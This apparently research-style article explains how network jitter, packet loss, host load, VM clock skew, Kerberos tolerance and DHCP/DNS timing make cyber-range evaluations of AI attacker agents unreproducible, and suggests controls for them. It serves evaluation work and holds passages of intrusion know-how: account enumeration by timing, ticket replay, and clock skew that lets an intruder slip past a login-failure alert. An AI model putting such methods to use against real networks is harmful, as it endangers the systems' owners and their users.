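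Jitter in netem can also cause unintended reordering. If two packets leave 1 millisecond apart and netem delays each by a random 40 to 60 milliseconds, with all values equally likely, the second overtakes the first about 45% of the time. On a real link, much of the jitter comes from queues, which keep packets in order. Heavy reordering can cause the sender to treat packets as lost, so it resends them and slows down. A designer can prevent this by giving netem a queue that preserves packet order.

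Adding delay with netem can also cause packet loss, even when the designer has set the loss to zero. By default, netem holds at most 1,000 packets at once and drops any that arrive when it is full. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, 20,000 packets per second are enough to fill it, and a fast scan could exceed that rate.

Recent Linux kernels let the user set a seed for netem's random packet losses, but the seed makes a link repeatable only when the traffic on it is already repeatable. The seed fixes only the sequence of drop decisions. It may determine, for example, that netem drops the 212th packet. If a mail program on a workstation sends one extra packet early in the run, the 212th packet is a different one, and so is every packet dropped after it.

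### A scan with lost packets

A port scan shows how a low loss rate can change what an attacker learns. Say that a network has 40 open ports and that 0.5% of probe exchanges fail because either the probe or the reply goes missing. Without retries, the chance that the scan misses at least one open port is

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%.$$

With one retry, the scan misses a port only if both exchanges fail, which has probability $0.005^2$, or 0.0025%. The chance of missing at least one of the 40 ports falls to about 0.1%.

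The second figure depends on the two losses being independent. If losses come in bursts and a retry soon after a failure fails 30% of the time, the scan misses each port with probability 0.15%. If the 40 ports are independent of each other, the scan misses at least one in about 6% of runs. A retry is therefore much more useful after the burst has ended.

The 18% is the chance of an incomplete scan, not of a failed attack. If the attack needs one particular port, the scan misses it in 0.5% of runs. If there are several ways in, a missing port may only change which one the attacker tries first. Most scanning tools retry, but the risk is larger when a language model writes its own quick scanner and takes a missing answer to mean that a firewall is blocking the port.

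Packet loss affects ordinary connections differently because the operating system resends lost packets. If the first packet of a new connection is lost, the machine typically resends it after about a second. The user sees a delay but no error, unless a time limit expires first.

### Load on the host

If the virtual machines on one host need more processors at once than it has, some of them wait, which slows everything running on them, including their responses to the network. Memory shortages cause more abrupt slowdowns. A hypervisor can allocate more memory to its machines than the host contains, on the assumption that they won't all use their full share. When they do, it has to move some of the contents to disk, which is thousands of times slower than memory.

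Because requests queue, response time rises faster than load. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and service times, the average response time is the unloaded time divided by $1 - u$, where $u$ is the share of time the device is busy. Suppose that each copy of a range keeps the host's disk busy 18% of the time. With one copy, disk requests take 1.2 times as long as on an idle disk. With three they take 2.2 times as long, and with five they take 10 times as long. Real disks don't follow this model exactly, and copies that start together cause longer delays because they all boot at once.

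Load can also distort a comparison between models. If testers run one model's attempts in a large batch and another's one at a time, the two models face ranges that behave differently despite being built from the same files. The fixed sleeps that Luo and colleagues describe also appear in attackers' scripts. A language model may write a script that starts a program, waits five seconds and reads its output. The output is ready in time on a quiet host, but on a busy one the model reads an empty file and may conclude that the program doesn't work.

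Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, measured how many flaky tests are affected by computing resources. They ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times in each of 16 settings, one unrestricted and 15 that restricted the processor, memory, disk, network or some combination. In these runs and a second round with settings typical of cloud services, they found 608 flaky tests, of which 283 (46.5%) failed significantly more or less often when resources were scarce. The 300 unrestricted runs revealed only 86 flaky tests, though the larger total also reflects many more runs.

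Failures became gradually more frequent as resource limits tightened. One test, which ran a small script under a time and memory budget, failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processor cores and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. Luo and colleagues had judged that 96% of the flaky tests they classified could fail on any platform. Silva and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because a test that can fail on any platform may still fail 40 times as often on a slow machine.

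Restricting the processor affected about 110 tests, memory 64, the disk about a dozen and the network only one. Most of the memory-sensitive tests came from a single project. This ranking probably doesn't carry over to ranges, because booting a dozen Windows machines uses the disk or network heavily and unit tests seldom do. The network restriction also limited only speed and didn't add delay or packet loss.

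### Anthropic's resource experiment

In February 2026, Anthropic tested how computing resources affect a language model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark whose tasks an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. The engineers ran it on Kubernetes, which distributes containers over a group of machines, and noticed that their scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

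The cause was how their system enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. A container has a guaranteed allocation, which the host reserves for it, and a hard limit, beyond which the host kills it. The engineers had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief peak in memory use could kill a container that would otherwise have finished. The leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

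The engineers then ran the benchmark in six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit, using the same Claude model, surrounding software and tasks. The infrastructure error rate fell at every step, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no limit.

Scores stayed within the noise between 1x and 3x ($p = 0.40$), even though errors fell by more than half. Most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while pursuing an approach that didn't work. From 3x to no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every rescued attempt had succeeded, roughly two of those points must have come from attempts that would not have crashed at 3x. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement ($p < 0.01$).

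Anthropic concludes that headroom up to about 3x mainly restores stability, while more headroom makes some tasks easier. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models first install many Python packages. This works with generous memory limits, but with strict ones the container runs out of memory during the installation. A language model that implements the mathematics itself can still succeed under strict limits, so the limit determines which approach the benchmark rewards.

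The effect had the same direction in other Anthropic models, but its size varied. The engineers also tested 227 software-repair problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, and gave the agent up to five times the baseline memory. The score rose by only 1.54 points, which is consistent with the lighter demands of those tasks.

For comparison, Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on a similar benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with no deliberate change to the setup. The largest resource effect is about as big as this variation. Repeating runs averages out random variation but does not remove the bias caused by an underpowered host. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points until the configurations are known to match.

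These were coding tasks in containers, not intrusions, so the effect on a range may be larger or smaller. An attacker's container can run out of memory in the same way, but giving the target network more resources also speeds up its defenders, because a faster log server raises alerts sooner. A 6-point shift would be impossible to detect in the ten runs commonly used for a range, so an evaluator could have this bias and never notice.

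### Recalibrating Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench has since revised its resource limits. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, changed 28 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that pass rates rose most on tasks where earlier failures were due to drift, mismatched resources or faulty specifications. No task in the set remained unsolved after the changes.

The notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2026) describe a wider recalibration using Anthropic's method, with calibration runs by the engineer who devised it. The maintainers first ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, processor capacity and memory, then chose settings that were reasonable in cost and didn't change the final scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. According to Snorkel AI, which contributes to the benchmark, testing had shown that agents were failing some tasks because the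 budget was too small for the work.

Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its maximum length. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8 in the same release, so the improvement can't be attributed to the resource settings alone. Even with the generous time limit, Sonnet 5 occasionally ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

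The maintainers treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so earlier results no longer count and testers must run everything again. Ranges would benefit from the same rule, because scores from a range with eight processors per server and a range with two come from different tests, even if the network diagram is identical.

To apply the method to a range, a tester would run the same attackers at several resource levels and look for a region where scores stop changing. Anthropic recommends setting the resource guarantee at the bottom of that region and the hard limit at the top. This is expensive because a range needs many more runs than a coding benchmark to detect a difference of a few points. A less expensive first step is to measure only infrastructure failures, which can stabilize before the scores do.

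### Controls and their cost

Reserving processors and memory for each virtual machine removes much of the load problem, but fewer copies of a network fit on the host because no other machine can use the reserved resources, even when they are idle. A network of 37 virtual machines, like the one in the Swedish experiment, needs 74 virtual processors if each machine has two. A host with 128 processors can hold one copy if each virtual processor has its own real one, or six if four virtual processors share each real one. Even with reservation, the machines may still compete for the disk.

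Testers can also limit how many copies run in parallel. A modest comparison requires 93 two-hour runs per model, which take 186 hours with one copy at a time and about 32 hours with six. As a compromise, testers can run several copies but keep the number fixed, and mix the models within each batch so that they share the same periods of light and heavy host load. Starting the copies a few minutes apart avoids simultaneous boots. Time dilation, which slows the clocks inside the machines to match an overloaded host, also saves hardware but lengthens the runs.

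Designers can give each network link a fixed profile of delay, jitter and loss. Using constant delay and no deliberate loss on links inside an office sacrifices little realism, because wired office networks rarely drop packets. Links between sites should have a longer delay and some jitter, as should the link from the attacker's machine if it is outside the company. A seeded schedule, such as ten seconds of heavy loss at a recorded minute, is easier to reproduce than dropping individual packets at random, because the schedule doesn't depend on the exact number of packets.

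A range with a single domain controller has no directory replication race, but it also leaves the intruder no outdated controller to exploit and no second controller to attack. Designers can keep two controllers and shorten the 15-second delay, since Windows lets administrators change both intervals. Between sites, the interval can't go below 15 minutes, and Microsoft's *Repl-Interval attribute* allows only multiples of 15 minutes, up to a week. It is better there to log when each change arrives at each controller and, if the attack depends on replication, to trigger it at a recorded time.

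Retries are easy to add, but their effect depends on which program makes them. A workstation's mail program behaves realistically when it retries a failed connection. If the software around the agent silently repeats every failed command, however, it does part of the attacker's work, and the repeated probes give the monitoring software more to detect. It is probably fairest to retry only when the tester's own equipment failed, for example when the connection between the agent and its first machine broke, and to record each retry.

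Delay can also help find races before the evaluation starts. Luo and colleagues estimated that a developer could expose 85% of the tests with missing waits by adding a single delay in the right place. Silva and colleagues found that reducing resources is a cost-effective way to reveal flaky tests. A range builder can delay one service by 30 seconds, or run a known attack on a deliberately slow host, and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, the builder can decide whether a real network would have the same race.

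Testers should log any conditions they do not control. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) recommends listing with every result the operating system and the versions of the tools, the model and the software around it. For a range, the list should also include the number of copies on the host, the reserved resources and the link profiles. Besides these settings, the tester needs measurements taken during the run, such as processor waiting time, disk response times and dropped packets, to at least check whether failures cluster in the slow runs.

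Some attacks need the timing variation that these controls remove. An intruder may try to replace a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it, which relies on the host pausing that program while the intruder's runs. If the range always schedules the two programs in the same way, the attack succeeds either every time or never, and repeated attempts don't improve a model's chance of success.

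Timing attacks can be too easy in a range with little jitter. A login service may take slightly longer to refuse a name that exists than one that doesn't, and an attacker can use the difference to find valid accounts. If the difference is $\delta$ and the standard deviation of the measured times is $\sigma$, the attacker needs about $18(\sigma/\delta)^2$ measurements of each name to separate the two averages by three standard errors. With a difference of 1 millisecond and jitter of 5 milliseconds, that is 450 measurements per name, enough to take time and attract attention. With jitter of only 0.1 milliseconds, one measurement is enough. A range with perfectly steady links would therefore overstate what the same attacker could do over a real network, while an overloaded host would understate it by adding jitter. For such attacks, the designer should match the jitter of a real link and let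 individual delays vary.

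## Clock drift and clock jumps

An overloaded host can make its virtual machines' clocks wrong, as well as delaying packets and programs. Windows logins depend on those clocks, so a server that is running, reachable and idle can still reject a correct password. Clock skew, the difference between two machines' clocks at one moment, comes from drift, when a clock runs slightly fast or slow, and from jumps, when a clock stops for a while or is set to a new time.

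### How a virtual machine keeps time

An operating system can measure time by setting a hardware timer to interrupt it at a fixed rate, such as 100 times a second, and counting the interrupts, or ticks. This is unreliable in a virtual machine, which may not be running when a tick is due. VMware (2008), the maker of a widely used hypervisor, explains in a guide that its products record the overdue ticks and deliver them later at a faster rate. If the backlog grows beyond 60 seconds, the virtual machine resets it to zero. The clock then stays a minute behind until something else corrects it.

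A virtual machine's clock also runs unevenly when its host is busy. According to *Time Synchronization In Virtual Machines*, by the time-server maker Meinberg, one second on that clock may take 1.1 seconds of real time, and a later one only 0.9. These errors mostly cancel and rarely affect a login, but they add noise to any short measurement made on that machine.

Instead of counting ticks, an operating system can read a counter that the processor advances with every cycle. A virtual machine that hasn't run for a while still reads the right value when it resumes. However, the operating system has to measure the counter's speed at boot, and VMware notes that this measurement is always slightly inaccurate. The same image can therefore gain time after one boot and lose it after the next. On older processors, the counter also slowed down when the processor did so to save power, but in a later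 post VMware describes the counter on newer processors as highly suitable for timekeeping.

Linux began moving away from tick counting with version 2.6.18, according to Broadcom, VMware's current owner. Ranges often include outdated systems because they are vulnerable, so the server designers expect an attacker to break into may be the most likely to lose time.

A paravirtual clock avoids the measurement at boot. *Timekeeping Virtualization for X86-Based Architectures* (Amsden, 2010) describes the one in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The host supplies a multiplier and an offset, which the virtual machine uses to convert the processor's counter into nanoseconds. If the virtual machine moves to a faster or slower host, the new host supplies new values.

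All of these methods measure elapsed time. A virtual machine gets the date by reading an emulated battery-powered clock at boot or by querying a time server. A synchronization service then corrects the clock while the machine runs. VMware Tools, VMware's add-on for guest systems, can copy the host's time once a minute. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) and the Windows Time service fetch the time over the network.

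### When two services correct the same clock

If a virtual machine keeps time by counting ticks and has a backlog of 40 seconds of ticks, its clock is 40 seconds behind. NTP may then set the clock forward by 40 seconds. The hypervisor can't detect this change, so it still delivers the overdue ticks, and the clock ends up about 40 seconds ahead. VMware says that this is infrequent and that NTP usually corrects the error on its next pass. VMware Tools can't reliably correct it, because in the versions that VMware's guide covers, the periodic check in Tools corrects only clocks that are behind, except on one old operating system.

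Two time services in one machine can also follow different sources. If the domain controller is seven minutes behind the host, the Windows Time service on a workstation sets the clock to the controller's time, and the hypervisor sets it forward again. A login from that workstation may succeed or fail depending on which service acted last. VMware recommends using only one service in each machine. VMware's own service works with the tick backlog and needs no network, while NTP can correct errors in both directions.

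### How fast a clock drifts

A clock with a constant rate error of 50 parts per million gains or loses 4.3 seconds a day, so it takes about 69 days to be off by five minutes, the limit that Windows logins normally allow. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. According to the IETF's draft standard *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2024), the current version of the protocol assumes that clock error grows at 15 parts per million. VMware says that ordinary timers run up to 100 parts per million fast or slow, and that errors of 800 or more have been observed in one type of timer.

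| Rate error (parts per million) | Error after a two-hour run | Error after a day | Time to reach five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 s | 1.3 s | 231 days |
| 50 | 0.4 s | 4.3 s | 69 days |
| 100 | 0.7 s | 8.6 s | 35 days |
| 800 | 5.8 s | 69 s | 4.3 days |

Two clocks that drift in opposite directions separate twice as fast. Even so, drift alone can't break a Windows login during a two-hour run, though it matters in a range that runs for weeks without synchronization. Lost ticks are more dangerous on a badly overloaded host, because a machine that drops five one-minute backlogs of ticks has reached the five-minute limit on clock difference.

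### What a restored snapshot does to the clock

When a machine is restored from a week-old memory snapshot, its clock is a week behind until something corrects it. At 50 parts per million, drift would take about 380 years to produce the same error. VMware Tools corrects the clock after a restore by default, even with its periodic check turned off. Designers who leave out VMware Tools to make the machines look less virtual also lose this correction.

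NTP does not reliably correct large clock errors. *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, 2010; RFC 5905), the protocol's specification, says that the NTP program stops immediately if the clock is off by more than 1,000 seconds. On a machine that is a week behind, the program would therefore shut down and leave the clock wrong for the whole run. VMware recommends an option that keeps the program running.

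Smaller jumps cause a temporary fault. Once NTP has synchronized a clock, it resets the clock only if the error stays above an eighth of a second for 15 minutes, which prevents unnecessary resets when the network is congested. A machine resumed from a snapshot taken ten minutes earlier is therefore ten minutes behind for at least the first 15 minutes of the run, and logins to it may fail during that time.

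If nobody corrects the clocks, they may still agree with one another. Each clock continues from the moment at which the operators saved its machine. If they save machine $i$ at time $s_i$ and resume it at time $r_i$, the skew between machines $i$ and $j$ is

$$(s_j - s_i) - (r_j - r_i).$$

Suppose a script saves 37 machines one after another at 20-second intervals, so the last save comes 12 minutes after the first. If all the machines resume at once, the first and last clocks differ by 12 minutes. If they resume in the same order at 12-second intervals, the difference is 4.8 minutes, just inside the limit for logins. At 10-second intervals it is 6 minutes, and logins between the two machines can fail. The speed of a restore depends on the host's disk, so logins can work after one restore and fail after another restore of the same snapshots.

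### Why Kerberos needs the time

Windows domains normally use the Kerberos login protocol. The domain controller checks a user's password and issues a ticket for the server the user wants to reach. The user's machine sends the ticket to that server with an authenticator, an encrypted message that contains the current time. The server compares this time with its own clock, so if an intruder copies the exchange and sends it again an hour later, the server rejects it as too old.

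*Kerberos V5* (Neuman 2005, RFC 4120), the protocol's specification, requires loosely synchronized clocks and gives five minutes as the typical tolerance. Microsoft's *Maximum tolerance for computer clock synchronization* gives the same default for Windows domains. STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 computer clock synchronization tolerance must be limited* (2026), which reproduces a US military security rule, still requires five minutes or less.

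The effect of a wrong clock depends on which machine has it. A workstation with a skewed clock may be unable to log in to any machine, while a skewed file server rejects everyone who connects to it using Kerberos. A skewed domain controller can stop logins across the network, because clients also check its clock. According to MIT's *Clock Skew*, part of the manual for another version of Kerberos, hosts reject responses from a login server whose clock differs too much from their own.

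Some clients can compensate for an error in their own clock by recording how far it differs from the domain controller's and adjusting later messages by that amount, as Neuman allows. An attacker's software may lack this feature, so a stolen password can work in one program and fail in another on the same machine. The adjustment doesn't help when the target server's clock is wrong, because the client sends the controller's time, which doesn't match the server's.

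Kerberos servers keep a record of recent authenticators so that nobody can use one twice, but this protection can also make them refuse valid requests. A server that loses the record, perhaps in a restart, must refuse all requests until the tolerance has passed, unless it has another defence against replay. A server that follows the specification could therefore reject logins for five minutes after a reboot, although real implementations may be less strict. If a client's clock is too coarse, two requests sent almost together can also carry the same timestamp, and the server rejects the second as a replay.

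### A valid password that fails

Suppose a model has recovered the password of a backup account that has access to a file server. The domain controller's clock is correct, but the file server's clock is seven minutes behind. The controller accepts the password and issues a ticket, but the file server rejects the ticket because of the time difference.

Kerberos has a separate error for clock skew, with code 0x25 according to Microsoft's *Authentication Errors are Caused by Unsynchronized Clocks*. But the attacker sees only what its software prints. A model may write a login script that prints "login failed" for every error, and then it can't tell a skewed clock from a wrong password. It may discard a working account, or try variations of the correct password until the account locks.

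The result can also depend on whether the model connects to the server by name or by numerical address. Windows usually falls back to an older login method, NTLM, when a user connects to a numerical address, and NTLM tolerates much larger clock differences. If the domain still allows NTLM, the same password may work with the address but fail with the name, and a model could reasonably conclude that the name is wrong.

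No one seems to have published a count of clock-skew errors in AI agents' runs, or a transcript that shows such an error. Happe and Cito (2025) released logs that could be used for a count. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, they tested an agent on Game of Active Directory, a public practice network of five Windows servers.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (Dos Santos, 2026) used the same practice network and restored it from a snapshot between runs. Dos Santos attributes the remaining variation to network timing, the order in which tools ran and the lifetimes of Kerberos tickets. Ticket lifetimes are a doubtful cause for tickets issued during a run, because Windows tickets last ten hours by default and each run stopped after at most eight. Such a ticket could expire only if the network used a shorter lifetime or a machine's clock jumped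 forward. Tickets saved in a snapshot could also expire.

In *ATTACKING ENTERPRISE NETWORKS*, a thread on the forum of the training company Hack The Box, a human trainee reports that the error persisted after two attempts to fetch the time from the network and one to set it by hand. Host synchronization can make the error persist by undoing each clock change within a minute, although the trainee may have had a different problem. The reply suggests giving the attacking program a false time without changing the machine's clock. A model that recognizes the error could do the same.

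### Tickets, certificates, codes and logs

A Kerberos ticket carries a start time and an end time, and the server checks both against its own clock with the same tolerance. Windows user tickets are normally renewable for up to seven days. Correcting the clock on a week-old snapshot therefore invalidates the tickets in its memory, including any that the designers left for an intruder to steal. Windows may fetch new tickets for users who are still signed in, but a ticket saved in a file stays expired.

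Certificates also have start and end dates, usually months or years apart. Clock skew of a few minutes rarely matters unless a certificate is only minutes old, and many issuers backdate certificates slightly to allow for it. The larger risk is that certificates expire as the range ages. If the range's designers issue one-year certificates in March 2026 and the range follows the real date, every service that depends on them can fail in March 2027, even though nobody has changed a file. Scores from before and after that date would not be comparable.

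One-time codes, which users type in addition to a password, tolerate much less clock error than Kerberos. The usual standard, RFC 6238, derives a new code from the time every 30 seconds and recommends that servers accept at most one earlier code to allow for delay. Suppose that a server does this and that the machine generating the codes is $s$ seconds behind. Codes used immediately always work up to $s = 30$, fail with probability $(s - 30)/30$ between 30 and 60 seconds, and always fail from 60 seconds. A clock that is 45 seconds behind therefore causes half of the logins to fail. A single abandoned backlog of ticks is enough to make every login fail, though it would not affect Kerberos.

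Skew also changes what defenders see. A monitoring rule might raise an alert when one account fails to log in to three servers within a minute. If one server's clock is two minutes behind and the rule uses the servers' own timestamps, the recorded failures span more than a minute and the intruder goes undetected. Using arrival times at the log collector would avoid this, but late reports would distort the result.

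Clock skew also makes it hard to compare service logs with an agent's requests. If two events on different machines are closer together in time than the skew between the machines' clocks, testers can't tell from the logs which came first. A simple remedy is to measure each machine's clock offset from the host at the start and end of a run. If the clock only drifted, testers can interpolate between the two measurements, but they need a separate log entry for any jump during the run.

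### Choosing a control

Most ranges need a single source of time. The domain controller can get the time from the host, and every other machine can get it from the controller, with all other periodic synchronization turned off. It doesn't matter much whether the shared time is correct, as long as all the machines have it. This setup reduces realism very little, because Windows domains normally distribute time from their controllers.

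A time source alone doesn't guarantee that clocks are correct when a run starts. Mills points out that authentication and time synchronization depend on each other, since keys have expiry dates and machines need the time to enforce them. In a Windows domain, a member uses its domain password to verify the time it receives, so a restored member with an outdated password may be unable to correct its clock. It is safer for operators to correct the clocks from outside, starting with the controller, and to begin the run only when every offset is below a second.

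Correcting the clocks to the real date causes saved tickets to expire, may simultaneously start all the jobs that came due during the missing week, and brings certificates closer to expiry with each evaluation. Trial copies of Windows Server, which practice networks often use, expire after 180 days and then shut down about once an hour. A range that follows the real date therefore needs regular rebuilding.

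The other option is to start every run at the same fictional date, say 9:00 on Tuesday, 3 March 2026. Certificates and saved tickets then have the same time left in every run, and the simulated users are always at the same point in their working week. With memory snapshots, operators can do this by leaving the clocks uncorrected, if they save and resume all the machines at the same pace. If the machines boot from disk, operators have to set the emulated hardware clock. VMware's products can start that clock at the same time on every boot, but operators have to turn off every form of host synchronization, including the corrections after a restore, because a single correction can return a machine to the real date.

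A fictional date causes problems when the range connects to outside systems. The machine the attacker logs in from must use the fictional date too, or Kerberos will reject its logins. The software that connects to the language model should run on a separate machine with the real date, because the model provider's certificate may not yet be valid on the fictional March date. Testers should also avoid including the real date in the model's instructions, since the model may try to explain or repair the difference between the two dates.

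Widening the Kerberos tolerance is a weaker fix. A tolerance of a day would hide most clock skew between machines, but it would make replay attacks easier and leave one-time codes and logs as unreliable as before. According to Microsoft's older policy page, the setting also returns to its default after a restart, so the failures could come back in the middle of a run. Microsoft's *Setting Clock Synchronization Tolerance to Prevent Replay Attacks* advises changing the limit only if there is strong reason to fear replay attacks.

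### Whether an intruder needs the skew

Unplanned clock skew between a company's machines adds very little to an intrusion test. Real networks have some skew, but administrators keep it small because users couldn't log in otherwise, and intruders don't usually rely on it. The best argument for keeping it is that an intruder's own machine may have the wrong time, and recognizing and compensating for the error is a real skill. A designer can test that skill by setting the attacker's machine ten minutes behind in every run, so that the skew doesn't depend on disk speed.

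Some attacks need a clock that can change. MIT's Kerberos manual says the limit on clock skew exists to stop intruders from turning back a clock to keep using expired tickets. Mills also assumes that an intruder may try to feed false time to NTP. In such attacks the intruder creates the skew, so the clocks can agree at the start of the run. But the time service must be real, and the hypervisor must not correct the clocks itself. A hypervisor that resets every clock once a minute can defeat the attack for a reason unrelated to the company's defences.

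Expiry is more important to preserve. A stolen ticket gives an intruder access for a limited time. The intruder must then renew it, steal another or find a longer-lasting credential, such as a certificate, which may remain valid after its owner changes the password. In a two-hour run with fresh ten-hour tickets, the tickets don't expire, so a model that never checks end times does as well as one that plans around them.

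Designers can include ticket expiry without running the range for a day. They can save the snapshot when an administrator's ticket has 40 minutes left and resume the whole network at that saved time, so the ticket expires 40 minutes into every run. Shortening the ticket lifetime for the whole domain is easier, but it makes every user's machine request tickets more often, which changes the traffic an intruder can observe. Slowing all the clocks together would keep them in agreement but would give the attacker more time to use each ticket.

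## DHCP and DNS timing

Even with a correct clock, a machine can't request a Kerberos ticket until it has an address from DHCP and can find the domain controller through DNS. Both protocols make machines wait, and some of the waits are random by design.

### From power-on to a usable address

*Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol* (RFC 2131; Droms, 1997) specifies a four-message exchange. The workstation broadcasts a search for servers, and any server on the subnet may offer an address. The workstation then broadcasts its choice, and the chosen server confirms it, granting a lease, which is the right to use the address for a limited time.

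A DHCP client should wait a random time between one and ten seconds before its first message, so that machines that start together don't all contact the server at once. If it gets no reply, it retries after about 4 seconds, then after about 8 more, and keeps doubling the delay up to 64 seconds. Droms specifies a random variation of up to one second either way for the 4- and 8-second delays and requires some randomness in the rest. The retries therefore come about 4, 12, 28, 60 and 124 seconds after the first message.

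A late DHCP server can change the order in which workstations join the network. Suppose the server is ready 31 seconds after power-on. Ignoring the random variation of up to a second in each retry delay, a workstation that sent its first message at 2 seconds retries at 30, just too early, and then not until 62. A workstation that started at 9 seconds retries at 37 and gets its address 25 seconds sooner.

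Before using the address, the workstation should check that no other machine has it. Droms recommends this check but doesn't specify how long it should take. *IPv4 Address Conflict Detection* (RFC 5227; Cheshire, 2008) supplies the missing values. The machine waits up to one second, broadcasts three probes one to two seconds apart, and then waits two more seconds for a reply, so the check takes 4 to 7 seconds. Including the initial DHCP wait, a workstation that follows both standards needs 5 to 17 seconds, or 11 on average, even if the server responds instantly.

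Cheshire also requires the check when a machine wakes from sleep or reconnects to a network. A restored snapshot can look like either of these to the operating system, so some machines may be unreachable for the first few seconds of a run.

Real clients often depart from these values. In *dhclient waits a random 0-4 seconds before trying to acquire a lease*, Espy reported a shorter initial wait in a common Linux client, but later doubted the report because it seemed to concern an older version. Two other Linux programs, systemd and the DHCP client dhcpcd, contain Cheshire's values unchanged, according to copies of their code in Tizen's *sd-ipv4acd* and the RTEMS operating system, respectively. But a program can contain the address conflict check without running it by default. The Fedora Project's *Enable IPv4 Address Conflict Detection by default* proposes turning it on for both DHCP and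 manually configured addresses, which implies that many Linux machines skip it and are ready several seconds sooner.

A Windows client that finds no DHCP server normally gives itself an address beginning with 169.254, which works only on the local subnet, and looks for a server again about every five minutes. If the DHCP server becomes ready just after the client gives up, the workstation may be cut off from the rest of the network for most of those five minutes.

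### Which machine gets which address

In the DHCP standard, Droms recommends that a server offer a client its current address if it has one, otherwise its previous address, otherwise the one it requests, and only then a new one from the pool. The standard doesn't specify which new address to choose. If the server offers the lowest free address and has no earlier records, the random waits at startup determine which machine gets which address. With 12 workstations, each has a 1 in 12 chance of getting the same address as in the previous run, so on average only one does. dnsmasq, a small DHCP server common in Linux labs, avoids this by default by deriving the address from the machine's hardware address.

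Which machine gets an address can determine whether an attack path exists. Suppose a firewall allows only the administrator's workstation, identified by its address, to reach the server subnet. If a receptionist's machine gets that address instead, an intruder needs control of the receptionist's machine, not the administrator's, to reach the servers directly.

A range can also combine restored workstations with a newly built DHCP server. Each workstation requests the address it had before, but the server has no record of it and, under Droms's rules, must not reply. After about a minute of retries, the workstation may continue using its old address until the lease ends. Meanwhile, the server may offer that address to a new client. Droms recommends that the server first ping the address, but the Windows firewall often blocks pings, leaving only the new client's check. If that check finds the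 conflict, the client should wait at least ten seconds before starting again. If neither check detects the conflict, both the workstation and the new client use the same address, and connections to it fail unpredictably.

A larger version of this fault occurs if operators accidentally connect two copies of a range to the same virtual network. Every machine then shares its address with its copy. Under Cheshire's rules, a machine with open connections may defend its address once, but it must give the address up if another conflict follows within ten seconds, unless its administrators have configured it never to give it up. After ten conflicts, a machine may try only one new address a minute.

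### When a lease ends during a run

A client tries to renew its lease with the original server halfway through the lease. If that server doesn't respond, the client broadcasts to any server from 87.5% of the lease onward. Droms recommends slightly randomizing both times so that machines that started together don't all renew at once. For a one-hour lease, these times are 30 minutes and 52.5 minutes. Between them, the client waits half the time left until the broadcast stage before each retry. It therefore tries again at about 41 and 47 minutes, so a single lost packet doesn't prevent renewal.

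DHCP clients renew their leases at the halfway point, so a lease usually expires only if the server is down or unreachable for a long time. It also means that a machine normally has between half and all of its lease left. If leases last an hour and an intruder or a fault stops the server at the start of a run, every workstation loses its address between 30 and 60 minutes into the run. When its lease expires, a client must immediately stop all network activity except requesting a new lease. If it gets the same address, it can continue, but a different address breaks its existing connections, including an intruder's remote session.

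A changed address also invalidates the attacker's notes. A language model may have recorded that an accountant's workstation is at one address and that a certain password works there. If another workstation now has that address, the model may try the password on the wrong machine and conclude that the password has changed. Recording machine names would help only if DNS already has the new addresses.

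Clock corrections can end leases even when the server is healthy, because each client measures its lease by its own clock. In a network that had been running for weeks before the snapshot, eight-day leases have between four and eight days left. Moving the clocks forward by a week would end about three quarters of them if the clients use the calendar clock to measure leases. The server would usually offer each machine its previous address, so most would be interrupted only briefly.

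### Registering a name

After a Windows workstation gets an address, it registers its name and address in DNS so that other machines can find it. Domains usually accept only authenticated updates, which the workstation signs using Kerberos, so it may fail to register if the domain controller starts late or its own clock is wrong. Until it registers, other machines can reach it by address but not by name.

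Each DNS record has a time to live, which limits how long other machines may cache it. Records that Windows workstations register last 20 minutes by default, according to *TTL value for A and PTR records*, a copy of a Microsoft policy description. Microsoft's documentation for Windows Server 2003 gives 10 minutes for the records that domain controllers register through Netlogon. If a workstation gets a new address mid-run, another machine may keep using the old one for up to 20 minutes, even if the workstation updates its record immediately.

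DNS records can also disappear through scavenging, in which a DNS server deletes records that machines haven't refreshed for a long time. Microsoft's *DNS troubleshooting guidance* lists scavenging as the most common cause of missing records. When a range's clocks jump forward by a month, every dynamic record looks a month old. If scavenging runs before the machines refresh their records, names that worked in the snapshot stop resolving.

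### Timeouts and the choice of server

According to Microsoft's *DNS client resolution timeouts*, a Windows client with one DNS server sends its query immediately and, if it gets no answer, again at 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. It gives up at 10 seconds. With two servers, it queries the first immediately, the second at 1 and 2 seconds, and both at 4 and 8 seconds. With three or more, it queries the first three in turn and then all of them at 4 and 8 seconds. A fourth server therefore gets no query for the first four seconds, and an attacker's program with a three-second limit will have timed out by then.

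A single lost packet can affect later lookups too. Microsoft's *DNS Clients and Timeouts (part 2)* says a server loses priority when it times out, so the client sends its next query to the other server. A Netgate Forum post quoting Microsoft's guidance says this lasts 15 minutes by default, unless the other server fails sooner. If a recent change hasn't reached both servers, the lost packet can determine whether the client sees it.

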